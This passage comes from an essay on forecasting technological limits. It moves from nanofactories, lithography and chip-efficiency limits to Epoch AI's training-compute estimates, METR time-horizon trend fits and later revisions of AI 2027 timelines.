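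As of 2026, no one has built a nanofactory, or a protein machine that builds a second generation of machines from harder materials. Designing a protein is much easier than it was in 1981, but better design software may not remove the constraints on the later steps, including the reliability of reactions at the tool tip and friction between moving parts.

### Why progress has been slow

After forty years, nobody has built a nanofactory. This could mean that a physical barrier exists, that nobody has paid for a serious attempt, or that the work is very hard. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that disagreement about feasibility had stalled the field. Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the science, though he accepted that ambitious projects had trouble getting funding.

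Money for direct work has been scarce. In 2013 the Foresight Institute had revenue of about $814,000, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. The American government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion in 2015, but there was no focused effort on molecular manufacturing. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field.

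Low spending does not show that more money would have worked. The government funded some relevant research, such as moving atoms with probes and assembling structures from DNA, which Jones argued had a direct bearing on Drexler's designs. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* is by a writer who once thought that nanotechnology would probably exist by now if the American military had feared that terrorists were researching it. He later changed his mind, partly from reading about the Manhattan Project and seeing how the world responded to COVID-19.

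A simple calculation shows how little the delay reveals. Suppose a forecaster in 1986 gave equal odds to three possibilities:

- A physical barrier rules the machines out.
- The machines are possible, but only a large, focused programme would produce them, and nobody funds one.
- Ordinary research has a 3% chance of producing them each year.

Under the first two possibilities, no machines would exist by 2026. Under the third, the chance of having none is about 30%, because 0.97 multiplied by itself 40 times is about 0.3. After forty years without a machine, the forecaster should lower the odds of the third possibility from 33% to 13% and raise each of the others to about 44%. The delay is evidence against molecular manufacturing emerging soon from ordinary research, but it does not distinguish a physical barrier from a lack of funding.

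The specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed in about 2015 thought that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to miss signs that dangerous capabilities were approaching, unless a government developed them in secret. Their view makes sense for a technology that still lacks its first tools, because each step would have to work in a laboratory before the next could begin. But people still did nearly all the design work at the time of the interviews, and AI could now shorten the time between steps.

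## Estimated limits on chips and on AI training

Computer chips are a better test of limit estimates than nanofactories. Engineers have calculated several times how far chip technology could go, and factories have later reached or passed the calculated limit. More recently, researchers have made similar calculations for AI training.

### The limit of optical lithography

Optical lithography projects a circuit pattern through a lens onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, called a resist. The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature it can print:

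smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The constant k accounts for all other factors, including the quality of the resist.

*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) describes how industry experts began using this equation in 1977 to predict the end of optical lithography. They took k to be about 1 and NA to be at most about 0.167, and they doubted that factories could use light with a wavelength below about 240 nanometres. These values give a limit of 1.44 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). The experts expected X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to replace optical lithography within about a decade.

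The figure of 0.167 looked like physics because it came from a second equation:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / NA²

Depth of focus is how far the wafer can sit from its ideal position before the image blurs. With k at 1, dividing the second equation by the first shows that the ratio of depth of focus to smallest feature size is 0.5/NA. Chip makers wanted a ratio of three, which requires an NA of 0.167. But that requirement came from how accurately factories could position a wafer at the time, not from a law of physics.

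Factories learned to control focus well enough to accept a ratio of one, which allows an NA of 0.5. The machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, which are very hard to build with an NA above 0.167. From 1978 manufacturers introduced machines with glass lenses, which Nikon and Canon then greatly improved. Better resists and process control lowered k to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. The table shows how these changes affect the limit if the wavelength stays at 240 nanometres.

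| Assumptions | k | NA | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.44 |
| Better lenses and focusing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Also better resists, in factories | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Also better resists, in laboratories | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The Rayleigh criterion remained correct while the limit fell sixfold. Physics restricts the values that go into the criterion. In air, NA cannot exceed 1, and k cannot fall below 0.25 when a single exposure prints evenly spaced lines. At 240 nanometres, that gives a limit of 0.06 microns, so the experts' figure was 24 times too large. Factories later got around this limit too, by using shorter wavelengths, putting water between the lens and the wafer, and splitting one pattern across several exposures.

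A mistaken limit can also change what people build. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Henderson points out that if X-ray lithography had replaced optical lithography on schedule, historians could have explained the change as a simple consequence of the Rayleigh criterion, and nobody would have discovered that the limit was wrong.

The rival methods did print finer lines. According to Fabian Pease, researchers used electron beams to draw lines narrower than 100 nanometres in 1960 and made a 10-nanometre feature three years later. But a fine beam takes a long time to draw a whole chip, so showing early on that such lines were possible didn't help predict when they could be mass-produced.

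### Predicted ends of Moore's law

In 1965, Gordon Moore extended the existing trend in components per chip by ten years and predicted chips with about 64,000 components in 1975. Thirty years after making the forecast, he recalled that he had not expected it to be very precise. Continuing the trend depended mainly on printing smaller features, so each prediction that optical lithography would reach its end also implied a threat to Moore's law.

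These predictions continued after the 1.44-micron limit had proved wrong. Henderson reported in 1994 that experts now put the limit at about 0.2 microns and that, at the current pace, the most advanced factories would have to replace light within three or four years. X-ray programmes had assumed a limit of 0.25 microns, according to SemiWiki. Griff Resor describes a later roadmap in which optical lithography would end before features reached 0.10 microns. The industry's 1999 roadmap listed up to five technologies for that size, but Semiconductor Digest's *So many options, so little time* criticised it for overlooking how far engineers could still extend optical methods. By 2006 factories were using light to make wires 0.09 microns wide. They did not adopt extreme ultraviolet light, one of the proposed replacements, until about 2019.

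A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Clock speeds climbed for decades until about 2005, when they reached 3 to 4 billion steps per second. They have risen only slowly since, even though transistors kept getting smaller. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, runs at 1.83 billion steps per second.

The cause was heat. A chip's power consumption is roughly proportional to

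number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance measures how much charge each transistor and its wiring must take on to switch. Making every part 30% smaller cuts capacitance by 30% and fits twice as many transistors into the same area. Suppose engineers also raise the clock speed by 40%. If the voltage falls by 30%, its square halves, and the chip gives off about as much heat per square centimetre as before. If the voltage stays the same, the heat per square centimetre doubles, and after five such generations it would be about 32 times as high.

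Voltage could not keep falling because transistors leak current even when they are off. At room temperature, lowering the controlling voltage by 60 millivolts reduces the current at most tenfold, so at a very low supply voltage the on and off currents differ little. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite a theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts, at which the two currents differ only fourfold. They also cite estimates of 200 and 500 millivolts for the practical minimum. Today's chips use about 700 millivolts.

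Forecasts about leakage were no more reliable than those about lithography. In the early 2000s the industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would account for most of a processor's power consumption by the end of the decade, but a 2014 study put the share below 2%. A new transistor shape, the FinFET, greatly reduced leakage during the 2010s.

Energy efficiency has kept improving since voltage scaling ended, but more slowly. The number of operations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years until 2000 and about every 2.7 years afterwards. This slowdown cut the improvement per decade from about a hundredfold to about thirteenfold.

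### Landauer's limit and the room left in CMOS

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer identified a limit that does not depend on lenses, transistors or any other component. Erasing a bit forces a memory that could be in either of two states into one of them. This lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is now Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must absorb heat of at least

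kT ln 2

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^−21, which is kT without the factor of ln 2.)

Switching a logic gate in a current chip takes between 10^−16 and 10^−13 joules, or 35,000 to 35 million times this minimum. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each operation on 16-bit numbers, enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. An ordinary chip could never get close to the limit, because each operation erases many bits, reliable switches need more than the minimum energy, and moving data along wires takes energy too.

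Ho and colleagues estimated how far CMOS, the standard type of chip circuit, could improve once these costs are included. They added two quantities:

- the energy to switch a transistor, multiplied by the number of transistors that switch in each operation
- the energy to charge the wires, which depends on their capacitance, length and number and on the square of the voltage

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" uses a range for each input to its estimate. For example, an operation on 4-bit numbers might need 30 transistors to switch, or 3,000. Combining random values from these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The paper assumes that an operation on 16-bit numbers takes 16 times as much energy, which puts the limit at about 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

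The standard deviation is a factor of five, so the room for improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years, until the mid-2040s. A fivefold error in the limit would move that date by only about six years. Progress would probably slow near the limit, as it usually does.

The estimate covers only chips that work much as today's do. Ho and colleagues excluded chips that carry data as light, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible circuits, which recover most of their energy instead of losing it as heat. Reversible circuits could avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing information. The 207-fold figure is therefore a reason to expect CMOS to stop improving eventually, but computers could continue to improve if one of the excluded designs became practical.

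### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for AI training

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of the four constraints it considered would allow by 2030. A training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
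|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips.

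The power estimate started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips drawing 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy per operation, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would divide the power needed by 24, so it would rise about 200-fold instead of 5,000-fold, to 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors.

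Epoch AI estimated that the web held about 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, about 30 times as many as the largest known training sets. Developers generally increased a model's size in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data would support a model 30 times as large and a training run with about 900 times as much computation. Text alone would therefore fall somewhat short of what the trend would require by 2030, but images, video and AI-written text could add more data.

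The estimate covered only what would be feasible. Reaching the 2030 figure would also require someone to choose to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What had happened to each constraint by late 2026

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the world was running AI chips equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s at the end of 2025. One developer would need the equivalent of almost 20 million for the 2030 run, more than the whole world had then. If the world total also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in early 2028, and a developer with a fifth of it would have enough.

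Limits on electricity supply have not stopped the growth either. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In a later paper with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, a range that includes the earlier figure of 6.

Construction time could slow growth even where there are enough power and chips. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but sites that need more than a gigawatt usually take years. Epoch AI gives a lead time of four to five years for Hyperion, a Meta project of more than 1.5 gigawatts. As sites grow, developers have to commit money further ahead, before they know whether the previous generation of AI systems has paid off.

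It is harder to say how close developers are to running out of data, because they do not publish what they use. The 2024 estimate mostly measured the quantity of data, but quality matters too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public data sets and public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, while better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Developers can therefore get more from a limited supply of text by selecting and filtering it more carefully.

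Nobody has tested the latency limit, because no publicly known training run has come anywhere near 3 × 10^30 operations.

### Better algorithms instead of larger training runs

The constraints have had less effect than expected, partly because some leading models did not need such large training runs. Training Llama 3.1 took about 4 × 10^25 operations in 2024, so fourfold annual growth would have led to about 6 × 10^26 by mid-2026. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities.

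The disclosure surprised outsiders, whose estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic had told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025). The disclosure covers "most" models from one company, so the largest may have used more. Vladimir Nesov makes this point about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). According to the same discussion, the count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success, so Anthropic did not simply move the computation to an uncounted stage.

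Reinforcement learning has improved models without a larger first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models predicted text about equally well after the first stage. But they went on to score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of test results.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside researchers, estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. The study used models' scores on many tests to place them on a single scale of capability, then separated the gains due to more computation from those due to better algorithms. At the estimated rate, 10^26 operations in 2026 would achieve as much as 3.6 × 10^27 with the methods of 2024.

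Patel and Han's results imply a much slower rate of about 1.9-fold a year, since their two factors multiply to about 44 over six years. But they studied only public methods and the first stage of training, and their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26.

The size of a training run matters because some algorithms help only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a method saves 10% of the computation in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Small experiments would then understate progress at the largest scale. A shortage of chips could then also slow algorithmic progress, since developers would gain less from new methods if they could not keep increasing the size of their runs.

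Whether the figure is sixfold or 1.9-fold greatly changes a milestone's date. Suppose a milestone would have taken 10^29 operations with mid-2024 methods, and that training runs grow fourfold a year, starting from Llama 3.1.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Date when training runs are large enough |
|---|---|
| None | early 2030 |
| 1.9-fold | mid-2028 |
| 6-fold | around the end of 2026 |

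The two estimated dates for the milestone are almost a year and a half apart, and even a perfect forecast of power and chip supply would not narrow that gap.

Computation remains scarce, and shortages of power or chips could slow AI progress by limiting how many experiments a company can run, even if they never limit the size of its largest training run. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosure of its loss curves, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in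 all of 2023.

Epoch AI's estimate could therefore be right about training runs and still be a poor guide to when AI will reach a given capability. Like the lithography and CMOS estimates, it covers only one way of improving the technology, and only while its assumptions about design hold. To predict a date from such a limit, a forecaster also has to judge whether the technology could improve in other ways.

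*Slowdown After 2028* makes that judgement explicit. It predicts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, about when natural text runs out, so matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's release could take another 20 to 25 years. But it expects a long delay only if AI is not already capable enough by about 2030 and if reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that models already have. AI systems solved open mathematical problems in 2026, which makes the second condition less likely but is not evidence about whether growth in computation will slow on schedule.

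## Trend curves fitted to AI capability tests

Estimates of chip, power and data supply help show how large a training run could become, but not what the resulting AI system could do, so researchers forecast abilities by fitting curves to test results. They most often use METR's series of time horizons, which measure ability in human working time. A milestone such as "can do a month of an engineer's work" corresponds to a level on this scale, but not to a percentage score on an exam.

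### From human working times to a trend line

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, such as writing a function or training a program to sort examples into categories, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or failure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks that METR used in early 2026. Engineers typically made about four attempts at each task. METR took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

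Each AI system then attempts the tasks, typically eight times each, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. This curve relates success to task length for a single system, so it involves no assumption about how AI grows over time.

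For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. A β of about 0.6 matches its results for that system and gives these chances of success:

| Length of task for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. On this curve, Opus 4.6 would be that reliable only on tasks of about one minute, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than 12 hours. The one-minute estimate is rough because the curve fits very short tasks poorly.

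To find the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

ln h = a + b × release date

If the natural logarithm of a capability measure rises in a straight line with slope b, the measure grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 0.69/b. METR published its first version of such a fit in March 2025, using the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that a system can complete half the time. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best system at that point had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

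Later estimates showed faster growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated separate rates for 2024 and for 2025 up to August. METR (2026) then enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results again, using much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

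| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt, 2025 to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

If the milestone is a horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks, reaching it from 50 minutes in March 2025 takes about 7.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the milestone arrives in August 2029, and at 3.6 months, in June 2027. A forecaster in March 2025 who trusted the long-run trend would have predicted a date about two years later than one who guessed the faster rate.

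*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the faster rate at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. A developer can easily increase a small budget item tenfold, but not one that already takes up half the budget. METR's November figure is still about tenfold a year, so the record does not yet show the slowdown.

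### An S-curve with its inflection point in June 2025

METR had also fitted an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading systems in METR's data and found an inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. They concluded that a plateau was at least plausible.

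Much of the difference probably comes from how the two groups measured error. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being 20% off counts equally for every system. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 20% error adds 0.64 to the sum of squares for GPT-4, whose horizon is 4 minutes, and about 750 for GPT-5, whose horizon is 137 minutes. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems, whose horizons happened to lie close to a straight line when plotted in minutes, and the middle of an S-curve is also nearly straight.

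Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its size. In a March 2026 note, METR said this uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. Ge and colleagues reported a squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because METR had not been trying to minimise squared error.

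They also proposed a reason for a slowdown. In their account, two technologies multiply each other:

horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability that comes mostly from a system's main training on large amounts of data. "Reasoning" is the ability to work through a problem in written steps before answering, which OpenAI began training into its systems with o1-preview in September 2024. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how much each part contributes. Each part follows an S-curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

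Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified case in which several equally fast S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. While all the curves are in their early phase, their product grows faster than any one of them. For example, two curves that each grow by 50% a year have a product that grows by 125%, because 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. Each curve soon stops contributing after it passes its inflection point, so the product keeps growing but at a lower percentage rate each time. It levels off after the last inflection point. A trend made this way continues only if new technologies keep arriving, like the successive S-curves behind the airspeed record.

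In the theorem, doubling times get longer as each component matures, but METR's doubling times were getting shorter. The fitted version can allow for this because reasoning improves at its own rate and starts contributing only in late 2024.

Measured time horizons exceeded the single S-curve's ceiling almost immediately. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this curve was around June 2025. The best horizons then were 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, so the ceiling must have been between three and four hours. Cotra reports that METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours by January 2026. Within a month of the paper's publication, METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

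The two-part model's forecast held up longer, staying close to METR's original exponential until July 2026. It then flattened, while the measured horizons continued to rise. Ge and colleagues had said that their plateau assumed no further breakthrough as large as reasoning. Such a breakthrough could explain the error, but a model with that condition is of little use for dating a milestone unless someone can forecast breakthroughs.

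Their main point still holds despite this failure. They wrote that data alone could not rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and they called exponential growth plausible. METR's straight line had an R² of 0.98, so it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms. Such a close fit to past data could not rule out a later slowdown, because early data are not enough to locate the ceiling of an S-curve.

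### Four shapes that fit the same results

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) reached a similar conclusion through a more careful comparison. It reanalysed METR's results with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of each question together. In this analysis, the AI systems are the students and the tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes people, plus a random amount, because tasks of the same length may not be equally hard.

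The reanalysis then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth of the horizon. A quadratic accelerates, a power law can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve has a ceiling. All four were about equally accurate at predicting results left out of the fit. The table gives their average dates for two milestones. It also gives the 95% range for a horizon of 125 years, which the post links to fully automated programming.

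| Shape | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | 95% range for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | none |

Each range is conditional on its curve shape being correct. Someone who gave the saturating shape a 25% chance would have to reduce the probability of ever reaching the milestone by 25%, and METR's results would give almost no reason to change the 25% estimate.

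The reanalysis also included a curve with a singularity date, when the curve goes to infinity. Fitting this curve barely shifted the range of likely dates from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about when, or whether, the singularity would occur.

Thomas Kwa, one of the METR researchers who developed the original method, replied that the accelerating and saturating curves would probably fit worse if the analysis included systems back to 2019. The refit with those systems still gave all four shapes similar scores, but it showed a bend that no single smooth curve followed well.

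Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether curves could forecast later results, which is harder than fitting past ones. It fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each of four series of test results, measured the forecast errors over the following months, then added one more result and repeated the test. Progress had sped up since 2023 in three of the series, including METR's time horizons. The best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test could not determine the current growth rate.

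Either a single jump to a faster rate or a continuing acceleration would explain the fall in doubling time from seven months to about four, but the two lead to very different dates for any milestone many doublings away.

Forecasts from these curves also depend on the choice of scale. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was not much harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI ability has steps of equal size, so whether progress looks exponential depends on the measure. Stating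 a milestone in hours avoids part of this problem because anyone can check whether a system has reached it, but a forecaster still has to assume that the next tenfold increase will be about as hard as the last.

The 80% horizon is harder to forecast than the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. The reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task. The second figure is lower because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length, and very easy tasks can't offset them because a success rate can't exceed 100%. A statistician who works with METR suggested that 5 minutes was too low, because the reanalysis treated errors in experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty. The choice between the two definitions shifts the forecast date of a one-month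 80% horizon by 11 to 20 months.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast to assume continuing acceleration is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. It drew on a superexponential curve for time horizons, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

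4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Such a curve reaches infinity on a finite date, but an infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population. If a system succeeded more than half the time on tasks of every length, its 50% time horizon would be infinite by definition. Going from a one-year project to a two-year project may also require little new skill. These are reasons to take the curve's shape seriously, but they don't show how much shorter each doubling should be than the last.

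An early check went against the scenario. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that the superexponential line reached four hours by the end of 2025 and doubted that any system would get there in time. The doubt was justified. Opus 4.5, one of the strongest systems at the end of that year, reached 42 minutes, just over a sixth of the line's value and about 11 months behind it at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

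The forecasters later pushed their dates back. By August 2026, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones.

Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected the milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They revised their forecasts mainly because METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They calculated that AI itself had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the original scenario.

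Their own model had assigned this a low probability. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was less than 4%. They therefore combined several simpler extrapolations with a filtered version of the model, which kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate.

| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in skill at choosing research, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
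| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Full model, filtered to match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods use evidence from the same company over the same few months, so the agreement adds little confidence. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI had caused the speed-up. The filtered model also relies on the few simulated futures that its designers had considered very unlikely. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, its forecast became slower, because many of the rejected futures had accelerated even faster.

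Lifland and colleagues could not firmly explain why their model had been wrong. Moving a forecast from 2029 to 2027 in three months may be a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but it shows that the earlier range was too narrow or that the forecasters are giving the new evidence too much weight.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the scenario is still far ahead of reality. He compared it with data OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the time horizons in the original scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. The scenario can be much too fast on time horizons and still too slow on research speed-up, which is the measure Lifland and colleagues had compared with events.

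### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test can distinguish between systems only if it contains tasks that some of them fail. METR's note of March 2026 described a suite of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the suite could measure, and the 95% range for its 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was so high because the suite had very few longer tasks that the system could fail.

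METR's note shows that near the end of a suite, a better record can produce a lower estimate. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed those results so that the system passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had made the fitted logistic curve shallower, so it took longer to fall to 50%. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% sooner, a shift that would not have happened if the suite had included plenty of long tasks.

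A handful of tasks also had a large effect. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the total, cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of experts' guesses fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest recorded times are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated its time. One rough correction for this noise lowered the horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. According to the statistician who commented on the Bayesian reanalysis, people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions.

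These errors affect forecast dates less than they affect estimated capability levels. The range from 5.3 to 66 hours spans about 3.6 doublings, or 16 months at a doubling time of 4.3 months. Lowering an estimate from 12 hours to 7 delays a milestone's forecast date by only about three months.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take people through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

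Multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged, because it shifts the line of logarithms up or down without tilting it. An error that grows with task length would tilt the line and change the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, those tasks would take an average engineer longer than the records suggest. Recent horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

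A test can also hide progress completely once AI systems reach its ceiling. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and new results had to wait for the longer tasks in November. The chart therefore gained no new points for six months.

When a test is scored as a percentage, results level off as they approach 100%, which can look as if progress has stopped. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4 in September 2026. The best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%.

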